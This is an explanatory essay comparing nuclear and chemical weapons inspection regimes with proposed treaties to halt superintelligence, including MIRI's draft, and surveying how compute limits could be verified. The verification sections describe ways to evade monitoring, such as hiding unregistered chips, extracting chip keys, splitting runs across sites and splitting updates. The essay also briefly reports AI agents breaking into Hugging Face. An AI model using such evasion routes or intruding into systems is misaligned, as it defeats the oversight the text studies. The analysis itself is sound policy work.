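Governments settled for something weaker when they founded the IAEA in 1957. President Eisenhower had proposed such an agency in 1953, after the Soviet Union and Britain had also built the bomb and secrecy had failed. The agency would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, and in return they would let inspectors check that no material went into weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The United States,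 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had already tested weapons, could keep them. The superpowers agreed on this during the Cold War largely because the inspections restrained other countries.

A state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the buildings that hold it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the state's accounts, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because enrichment leaves microscopic particles of uranium that are very hard to clean away. If something does not match, the agency asks for an explanation and its director general reports to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that only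 the Council can then order sanctions or military action.

Undeclared sites are harder to deal with. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until the 1991 Gulf War. The agency's members responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

The OPCW, which governments modelled on the IAEA, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its 193 member states may not keep chemical weapons. Each must declare any stocks and production plants, destroy them while inspectors watch, and open its chemical industry to routine visits. By 2023 the organisation had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, including the large American and Russian ones.

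A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, and the suspect has no right to refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection. By the end of 2024, no member had demanded one.

### Iran

Iran began a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s, and an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed the violations, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal in which Iran limited its programme and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 because the first Trump administration thought the deal too weak. The IAEA verified that Iran kept complying for a time, but Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. Wasil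 concludes that agreements are sensitive to changes of political leadership.

A later dispute, over traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites in Iran, ended in war. By June 2025 Iran had failed for more than six years to resolve such concerns, according to the statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States later joined in. As of November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

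Inspectors have since returned to many undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. After the Board passed another resolution in November 2025, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections there (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A new war in February 2026 brought more strikes. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, some 15 months after its finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia and China opposed (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). In the following quarter, the only site the agency inspected in Iran was the Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

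For almost a year and a half, IAEA inspectors have not seen Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, material they normally aim to check every month. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, as 440.9 kilograms. That amount contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten after further enrichment.

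Iran answers, in Press TV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), that normal inspection under continuous attack is "materially impracticable". The Western powers reply that Iran's legal obligations remain in force. Whichever side is right about the law, other governments will have noticed that the bombing began one day after Iran declared a new plant. A country that feared attack might hesitate to tell inspectors which of its data centres mattered most.

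The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way round the Security Council veto. Any remaining party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore only help bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could copy it, although the renewed sanctions have not got inspectors back into Iran's bombed sites.

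### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta district of Damascus, and gave up its declared stocks within about a year. In October 2014, The Trench published an interview with the OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, titled *I do not see any country able to use chemical weapons anymore*. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons. Its air force dropped sarin in March 2017, OPCW investigators identified it as the culprit in April 2020, and the members suspended Syria's rights a year later. Stronger measures needed the Security Council's approval, and Russia used its veto there to protect Syria.

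Less happened when the suspect was a permanent member of the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia's army had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. It imposed sanctions, and Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. But Wasil and colleagues found that year that the OPCW had opened no official inspection because it considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated".

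The inspectorates' record looks better beside that of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret germ-weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff, and the outside world learned its scale only from defectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore regard verification as essential. But insiders and opponents also exposed the Iranian programme in 2002, before inspectors confirmed it. An AI body might need whistleblower protections as much as inspectors.

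### How AI differs from weapons

Nuclear control is possible because nobody can build a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make. The US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), on which Baruch drew, has a chapter called "The Problem Has Definable Boundaries". Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since they come from few suppliers and the data centres that house them use a lot of power.

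The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls as algorithms improve. If that compute halved every year, a limit would have to be 32 times lower after five years to stop the same system, and would eventually cover ordinary computers. Nuclear inspectors can also detect uranium particles in dust, but chips leave no such trace. The same chips can train a dangerous model or a weather-forecasting model, and inspectors would need technical checks to tell which.

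A more basic problem is that a trained model is a file, which someone can copy without changing the original. Uranium can be in only one place at a time, so inspectors can add up what entered a plant, subtract what left and check that the remainder is there. But no audit of a developer's computers would show how many copies of a model existed elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to act before or during training, or control the chips on which large models run. Chemical weapons inspectors are beginning to face a similar difficulty. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, published in Modern Diplomacy, points out that their treaty relies on controlling toxins, ingredients and factories, while AI shifts some of the risk to algorithms and data.

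Governments owned the nuclear programmes of 1946, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, from the National University of Singapore, describes oversight as primarily a "public-private problem" and only secondarily a contest between East and West. On this point the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, is the better precedent, because it inspects private factories and every member must have a national authority and laws that bind its companies. Trade secrets would still be a difficulty, and a thief can copy a model far more easily than a chemical plant. In 2001 the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons partly to protect its firms' trade secrets.

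Nuclear and chemical technology also have great civilian value, and both inspectorates offer members technical help as a reward for taking part. But most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, so a country can have nuclear electricity without material close to weapons grade. With AI, the model best at finding drugs may also be the best at designing a pathogen, so a state that gave it up would lose both abilities.

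Chlorine is a closer parallel. The chemical weapons treaty forbids using it as a weapon, as Syria did, but leaves the substance legal because the world needs it to purify water. A similar rule for AI could permit powerful models and punish their misuse. It would not cover a system that escaped its developer's control, because nobody would have intended the harm.

The inspectorates are also slow. The IAEA's Board took more than six years to move from suspicion to a finding against Iran, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. An AI inspectorate that worked at that pace would be reporting on systems that hardly anyone still used. It would need the power to halt a training run before hearing an appeal. Baruch wanted a similar power over nuclear plants, but the Soviet Union would not accept it.

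The risk of losing control could make agreement on AI easier to reach than agreement on nuclear weapons. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, observes that nuclear weapons have stayed under human command, but a superintelligence might not. A state can benefit from having a bomb, whereas a system that its makers cannot control endangers them too. Rival governments would then have the same reason to avoid it, provided they believed in the danger. Hiroshima showed that atomic bombs worked, but Wasil notes that experts still disagree about whether, when and how the gravest threats from AI would arise. The break-ins of 2026 have not settled the disagreement.

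### Whether the model is worth copying

Üzümcü, who led the OPCW through the worst of the Syrian case, sees reason for hope in this history. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in *Time* in September 2026, he and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argued that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had held this position for years. In 2023 she and The Elders, a group of former leaders that she then chaired, called for an international AI safety body because they thought the industry could not be left to regulate itself. A year later she complained that the commitments made at a summit in Seoul were still voluntary.

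The inspectorates' record partly supports using them as models. The declared chemical arsenals have been destroyed, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s, although inspections are just one of the reasons. Inspectors have also given governments that disagreed about Iran a common set of facts to argue from, which no institution does for AI.

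The objection that the IAEA mainly inspects the wrong countries for this purpose is harder to answer. The five recognised nuclear powers admit its inspectors only to sites that they choose to offer, and nearly all frontier AI developers are in two of those five, the United States and China. An AI inspectorate on the same pattern would restrain other countries but not these two. To include them, it would need access that neither has ever granted the IAEA. The United States does admit chemical inspectors, but it had decided to give up chemical weapons before the treaty took effect.

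The START treaties between the United States and Russia are a better precedent for leading powers that inspect each other. Under the first, which took effect in 1994, inspectors monitored certain missile facilities around the clock and could examine every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. Each country could check what the other had without depending on an international agency. But Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The last of the treaties expired in February 2026, and China never belonged to any of them.

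Wasil does not expect an agreement on AI to last forever either. He thinks it should give researchers time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, to learn how to understand and control advanced systems. By that standard the START treaties did well, since they provided inspections for most of 25 years. A permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would have to survive every war and change of government.

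## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Few people who want a ban on superintelligence have drafted a treaty to impose it. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded, did so in November 2025. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out fifteen articles under which states would stop developers from making general AI more capable, possibly for decades, while people could keep using existing systems. The draft has no legal force. A conference version of the paper appeared under the same title in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026).

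The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition resembles one of the tests in the bill from Sanders and Casar and is just as hard to apply in a laboratory. In practice, the treaty would rely on limiting the compute, chips and better methods that developers need to build such a system. Anyone who exceeded the compute limits without permission would legally count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their purpose.

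### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would found the coalition, because most frontier developers are in those two countries and a halt by only one of them would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to have enough combined influence to bring in nearly every other state.

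Taiwan is a difficult case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept that it is a state. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

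Each founding government would use its own intelligence services to check compliance, and the coalition's staff would have to give both governments everything they learned, so neither would have to trust the other.

### The compute thresholds

The draft sets limits for new models and stricter limits for further training of a finished model (post-training).

| Operations used in the training run | New model | Further training of a finished model |
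|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Legal without approval | Legal without approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Legal with approval and monitoring | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Legal with approval and monitoring | Illegal |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal | Illegal |

The upper limit on training compute is low, at a tenth of the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities". DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they want a wide margin.

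By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Those models would remain legal to use. Many are free to download, so no government could recall them, but a large update needs hardware that governments can watch. This is why the limit for updates is lower.

A developer who wanted to train in the monitored range would first have to report the code, the data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's staff could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities worried them. The staff could also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology, unless the United States or China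 objected.

### Chips and data centres

The draft treaty measures hardware in units of the H100, a data-centre AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On the authors' assumptions, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in under three hours.

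States would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a shared facility and use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the authors' own timetable puts the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day but allows two years to find the smallest. The authors also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those chips may not appear in legitimate companies' sales records.

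The coalition would monitor new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Even between members, sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could keep using the machines for years after leaving the treaty. Data centres could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could tell that nobody was using the chips for illegal training. Otherwise the owner would have to switch the chips off.

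Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if states keep the chips, a government that decided to cheat would already have the hardware and could move quickly. If states destroyed the chips and the factories, a cheating government might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of current AI.

### Restricted research

The draft restricts research on training methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or drastically cut the compute it needs, because better methods would make the compute limits less effective. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored sites, and work on better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them.

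The coalition's staff would class each restricted activity as prohibited or as controlled, which would let it continue under supervision. Members would have to prevent anyone on their territory from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Applied work in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

Each country would need an agency to explain these rules to researchers and punish violations. The United States and China could interview researchers, track where former AI developers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and just a few of them might be able to develop a new approach to AI on ordinary computers.

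### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and all its decisions would need their consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate monitoring, maintain the thresholds and the list of approved methods, and test new models. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

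Other members could propose amendments, which the Council would be free to ignore. They could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The consensus rule greatly weakens the treaty where it matters most, because China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites and block findings that they had broken the rules. The chemical weapons treaty is stricter, because it gives a suspected member no veto. The paper argues that the two powers would rely on their own intelligence anyway, together with whistleblowers, whom members would have to protect and offer asylum. That might be enough to detect a large secret project, but it would not give other countries a neutral judgement on who was telling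 the truth.

### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

A member accused of breaking the treaty would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

The draft also allows members to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage by hackers, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a state would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to limit the harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could act without asking the Council, which would review the attack afterwards.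 The United States and China could each block a finding against itself in this review too.

These provisions apply to countries that never signed. A non-member that trained a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the limit. Members would then presume that the country was trying to build superintelligence, and the treaty would permit them to use force as a last resort.

A member could withdraw from the treaty on 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Afterwards it would face the same threat of force as any other non-member.

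### Ending the halt

None of the fifteen articles contains a condition for ending the halt. The treaty would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and the Council could amend it by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place even if everyone else wanted to lift it.

Scher and colleagues do suggest some conditions in the accompanying report. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of several years of solving problems, and experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls against misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power.

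Alignment researchers would probably struggle to build that record without access to more capable systems, a problem that Bostrom and Ball raised about any ban. The exemption for safety evaluations might help, but only if both powers agreed to each use of it. Some companies hope early AGI can do the research, in which case a short pause might be enough. The authors consider this plan an irresponsible gamble because early AGI might be too weak to solve the problem or might itself be uncontrollable. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that can last longer in case it does not.

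### Three cases

Suppose a university trains a small language model with 5 × 10²¹ operations on 16 H100s, which takes less than four days. The university needs no permission, because the run is below 10²² operations and the cluster does not exceed the limit of 16 H100s. MIRI notes in a May 2026 summary of the draft that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about this size. If the laboratory adds a seventeenth chip, the whole cluster must move to a declared facility. If the experiment is meant to test a much more efficient way of training general-purpose AI, the research may be illegal however small the model is.

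Suppose a company wants to improve an existing model's knowledge of tax law. It could legally make an update of 3 × 10²² operations if the American and Chinese inspectors approved it and the company used methods on the approved list. An update of 2 × 10²³ operations would be illegal, although the company could ask to train a new model from scratch with the same amount of compute. The company might try to avoid the limit by splitting the work into several smaller updates. The article on training has no rule for adding them up, so the inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse. Writing better instructions for the model would need no approval, because that does not change the model.

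A state might plan a training run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s, which would take about twelve days and use a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Even if the Council ordered an inspection as soon as the run began, the run could pass the limit long before the inspectors' 24-hour deadline, though they might still arrive in time to prevent its completion. Other governments would therefore need to detect the preparations. If the state was an ordinary member, the Council could order it to stop and take away its chips. If it was outside the treaty, it would probably have had trouble buying so many chips, and it could face sanctions or an attack before the run began. If it was the United States or China, it could veto any action by the Council, and the other power would have to choose between tolerating the violation and confronting a nuclear-armed state.

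### The treaty published with the book

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a separate draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". It has the same compute thresholds, the same limit of 16 H100s and almost the same rules on the use of force. The main difference is who would be in charge. This draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency made up of an Executive Council, a Technical Secretariat and a Conference of the Parties in which every member state has a vote.

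| | MIRI's agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China, with room for more | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the Conference elects |
| Council's decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority, with no vetoes |
| Runs in the monitored range | Inspectors from both powers must approve | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, but the agency can take more time |
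| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Restricted research on AI methods | Work that would significantly advance general AI or drastically cut the compute it needs | Any improvement to the abilities or efficiency of frontier models, and any research into AI other than machine learning |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council | No member may object |
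| Budget | Council members pay | All members pay |

The book's treaty would be fairer to smaller countries and better at policing the large ones, since eight votes on a full Council would be enough to send inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre. For the same reason, neither power is likely to sign it. Both can veto Security Council decisions, but under this treaty a majority could overrule them, even to raise or lower the thresholds. Scher and colleagues chose a smaller Council because they think any agreement has to reflect the power of the two leading states, and because fewer members can change the rules faster. Their version seems more likely to come into force but gives less protection against its two most important members.

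The research rules also differ considerably. The book's treaty would restrict a new technique that made a chatbot slightly cheaper to run. MIRI's version probably would not, although the treaty's staff could later change which research is restricted, unless the Council vetoed the change.

### Missing political will

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign. They also admit that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They reply that leaders who took even a 10% chance of human extinction seriously would accept these drawbacks, and that governments can start with less demanding steps.

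In the paper's example, the two powers begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They then set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They test verification methods and negotiate the ban only after taking these steps. The early steps would be useful even if the ban never followed. But they would require neither country to give up anything important, so completing them would be only weak evidence that either was ready to halt development.

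MIRI's *Summary* adds that political will can appear suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss. The break-ins two months after its publication helped produce the bill from Sanders and Casar, but in September the Trump administration still opposed new international structures. It may take a much worse incident to change that position, and waiting for one is unsafe because the treaty is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

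### Limits on scientific freedom

The authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary because better methods would eventually let people train dangerous systems on consumer computers, which governments would then have to monitor too. Monitoring a few thousand specialists seems less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computers.

The precedents they cite give only partial support. The biologists who agreed at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, to forgo certain dangerous experiments with DNA did so voluntarily. Since 1946, American law has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. Nuclear weapons design was also a narrow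 subject that few people outside government studied. Universities around the world teach methods for training AI, so a ban on teaching them would affect far more people, many of whom have no interest in superintelligence.

### Coercion of outsiders

The draft extends the right of self-defence to pre-emptive strikes, on the argument that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive too fast for a later response. The UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Members could agree among themselves to accept the draft's broader reading, but this would not make a strike on an outsider lawful, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not signed it.

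MIRI replies that force should seldom be necessary. Countries that joined would get access to computing clusters, technical help and partial funding for monitoring, while those that stayed out would struggle to get chips and could not sell their AI services to members. Since chips wear out, outsiders would fall further behind each year. This is a sensible answer for most countries, which could not build frontier models now.

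MIRI's examples for the harder cases, North Korea and Iran, are less encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Attacks on Iran damaged its nuclear programme, but inspectors have lost sight of its enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues defend spelling out the use of force, arguing that clear warnings deter better and written limits make abuse less likely. But a threat to bomb data centres would hardly be credible against an outsider with nuclear weapons.

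### Concentration of power

The treaty would give two governments control over the world's supply of advanced AI chips, a list of the people able to work on AI, and the right to question those people. The draft also allows for a remote switch that the Council could use to disable a member's chips if it could not verify their use. Countries that depended on AI for their hospitals or banks would have reason to fear that switch, particularly because they would have no vote on when to use it.

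The authors reply that without the treaty, a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. They propose to reduce the danger from the treaty itself by giving its authorities narrowly defined powers and making their work transparent. The comparison is fair but limited, because it assumes that the company could control its superintelligence, which the authors themselves doubt. People who think superintelligence is far off will focus only on the power the treaty would create now.

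### Thresholds that age

Progress in methods makes any fixed threshold less safe each year, and Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to slow that progress. The coalition's staff would also test models trained in the monitored range and lower the limits if the results were worrying.

That works only while the limits remain high enough to enforce. When MIRI explained its choice of thresholds on an online forum, one commenter thought it possible that 10²⁰ operations would be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can do that many in about 27 hours. No inspectorate could find every such chip, and the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on finding them all. MIRI does not claim that its plan would still work if so little computation turned out to be enough. It believed in 2025 that the plan would be sufficient if adopted soon, and warned that delay could undermine it.

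The delay has already exposed a gap that lower training limits would not close. The draft would let people keep using any model trained before the treaty took effect, unless it was a superintelligence. The authors accepted this because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building one. They recognised that if developers trained models that could, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more invasive monitoring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were models that had already been trained, so the draft would have allowed their developer to keep running them.

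## How a limit on AI development could be verified

MIRI's draft treaty limits training runs by their number of operations, which no inspector can see. Inspectors can see chips, however, and a limit on operations is in practice a limit on how many chips work together and for how long. Consider a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that a developer manages to use at 40% of its capacity. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs

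0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

A developer needs about 32,000 such chips to reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, which take up a large building and draw tens of megawatts. Reaching 10²⁴ operations takes about 320 chips, which fit in one room.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by the MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart (2024), is the fullest survey of how governments could check such limits. It assumes that the United States and China have made an agreement and that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It then examines how each could locate the other's AI chips, confirm that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and check that a test of a model is authentic. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements if they badly wanted to, but most of the techniques need years of development.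 Until then, on-site inspectors could often do the same job.

### Locating the chips

Each government would first declare which data centres hold AI chips. A central register would list the chips' owners, numbers and locations, and owners would update it whenever they sold or moved chips. Inspectors would visit, choose chips at random from the register and check that they were there. Between visits, cameras and guarded perimeters would show whether anyone had removed chips.

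Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing, inspectors who check *n* chips will find at least one gap with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose a data centre has declared 32,000 chips, but 320 of them, enough for the smaller training run above, are somewhere else. Then *f* is 1%, and inspectors who check 300 chips have a 95% chance of discovering that some are missing.

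Chips that never entered the register are a bigger problem. Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they went. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which are hard to tell from the tens of thousands of ordinary ones. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to help find the remaining chips.

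Governments could set up a register of AI chips in less than a year and start inspections with existing technology. The obstacle is that a register would reveal the locations of a country's most valuable computing sites to rivals, and few governments would readily share those after the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants. The register also wouldn't show what the chips are doing.

Checking a chip's general location remotely would be less intrusive than sending someone from another country to the building. Servers around the world would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. But the method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. Some chips, including the H100,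 already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against a determined state.

A sufficiently secure chip was expected to take at least two years to develop, and new chips would then take more than a year to make up most of those in use. A faster option is to add a small secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

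These estimates date from November 2024, but the periods they give start when serious work begins. In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, still described data-centre verification as possible "within a few years" if governments and researchers made a serious effort. *Article VII*, the part of the book's treaty on chip use, also assumes that owners could get round remote monitoring based on current technology.

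### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ignore sites that could not contribute much to a large training run. But they can ignore fewer sites as developers get better at spreading one run across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites, since a state hiding a run would have reason to divide it up.

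At the sites that remain, the operator would keep a log of which chips did what work and when. Inspectors would check the log and work out whether the unexplained time was long enough for an illegal run. In 90 days, a data centre with 10,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so it could not reach a limit of 10²⁶ even if every chip worked on one forbidden model. But if the limit were 10²⁴, about 3% of the chips' time would be enough, so the operator would have to account for the other 97%. With 100,000 chips, the operator would have to account for 99.7%. A low limit is therefore much harder to verify than a high one, particularly where there are many chips.

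Inspectors could test the log by repeating a random selection of the work and checking whether they got the same results. If 3% of the entries were false, repeating 100 equal pieces of work would expose at least one false entry about 95% of the time. In the larger data centre, where 0.3% is too much, inspectors would have to repeat about 1,000 pieces. Finding somewhere to repeat the work is difficult, because it has to run on computers that both governments trust not to leak the code, the data and the model, which may be among a company's or a military's most valuable secrets. No such data centre exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".

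Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. An operator could arrange chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and the owner could no longer freely use the chips for legal training. The method works better for high limits than for low ones, because even one group can do a fair amount of training in a year.

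The secure processor that reports a chip's location could also save occasional snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the log, or control which other chips it can communicate with. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They were less confident about using power consumption to judge from outside what work chips are doing, because a state could try to disguise one kind of work as another. MIRI still listed that method in March 2026, along with logs and repeated samples.

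### Confirming that a test is authentic

A government cannot learn what a rival's model can do by counting the rival's chips. The two governments might agree to test each other's models, for example to confirm that neither side was close to automating AI research. But the country being tested would not want to hand over its model, because someone could steal a copy. The testers would not want to reveal their questions either, because a developer who knew them could train the model to pass or fail.

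Many modern chips can create a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the computer that runs only approved code and hides its contents even from the machine's owner. Both governments would first inspect and approve the testing program. The developer would then load the model into the sealed area, and the testers would load their questions. The program would run the test and release only the result. It would also calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. If the models in daily use had the same fingerprint, the testers would know they had examined the right one.

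If done properly, this would be the least intrusive of the checks, because each government would learn little more than a score and a fingerprint. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of the technology, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic forms of the test to be available soon. They were not confident that the chips would keep out a well-funded intelligence service. The fingerprints also have to come from the computers that run the model, so the check works only if the locations of those computers are known. A developer that updates its model weekly would need a new test each time.

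A sealed computer can guarantee that nobody swapped the model being tested, but the test may still be uninformative. A model's abilities depend partly on the tools and instructions it receives, so a test of the model alone may miss what it could do as an agent. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, in *Scientific American*, reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them.

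### Restrictions on research

Rules against research would be harder to verify than limits on training, since research may leave little physical trace. Writing alone in 2026, Scher cited an analysis of the innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft does not require clusters of up to 16 H100s to be declared, so people could do some of the restricted research on unmonitored machines.

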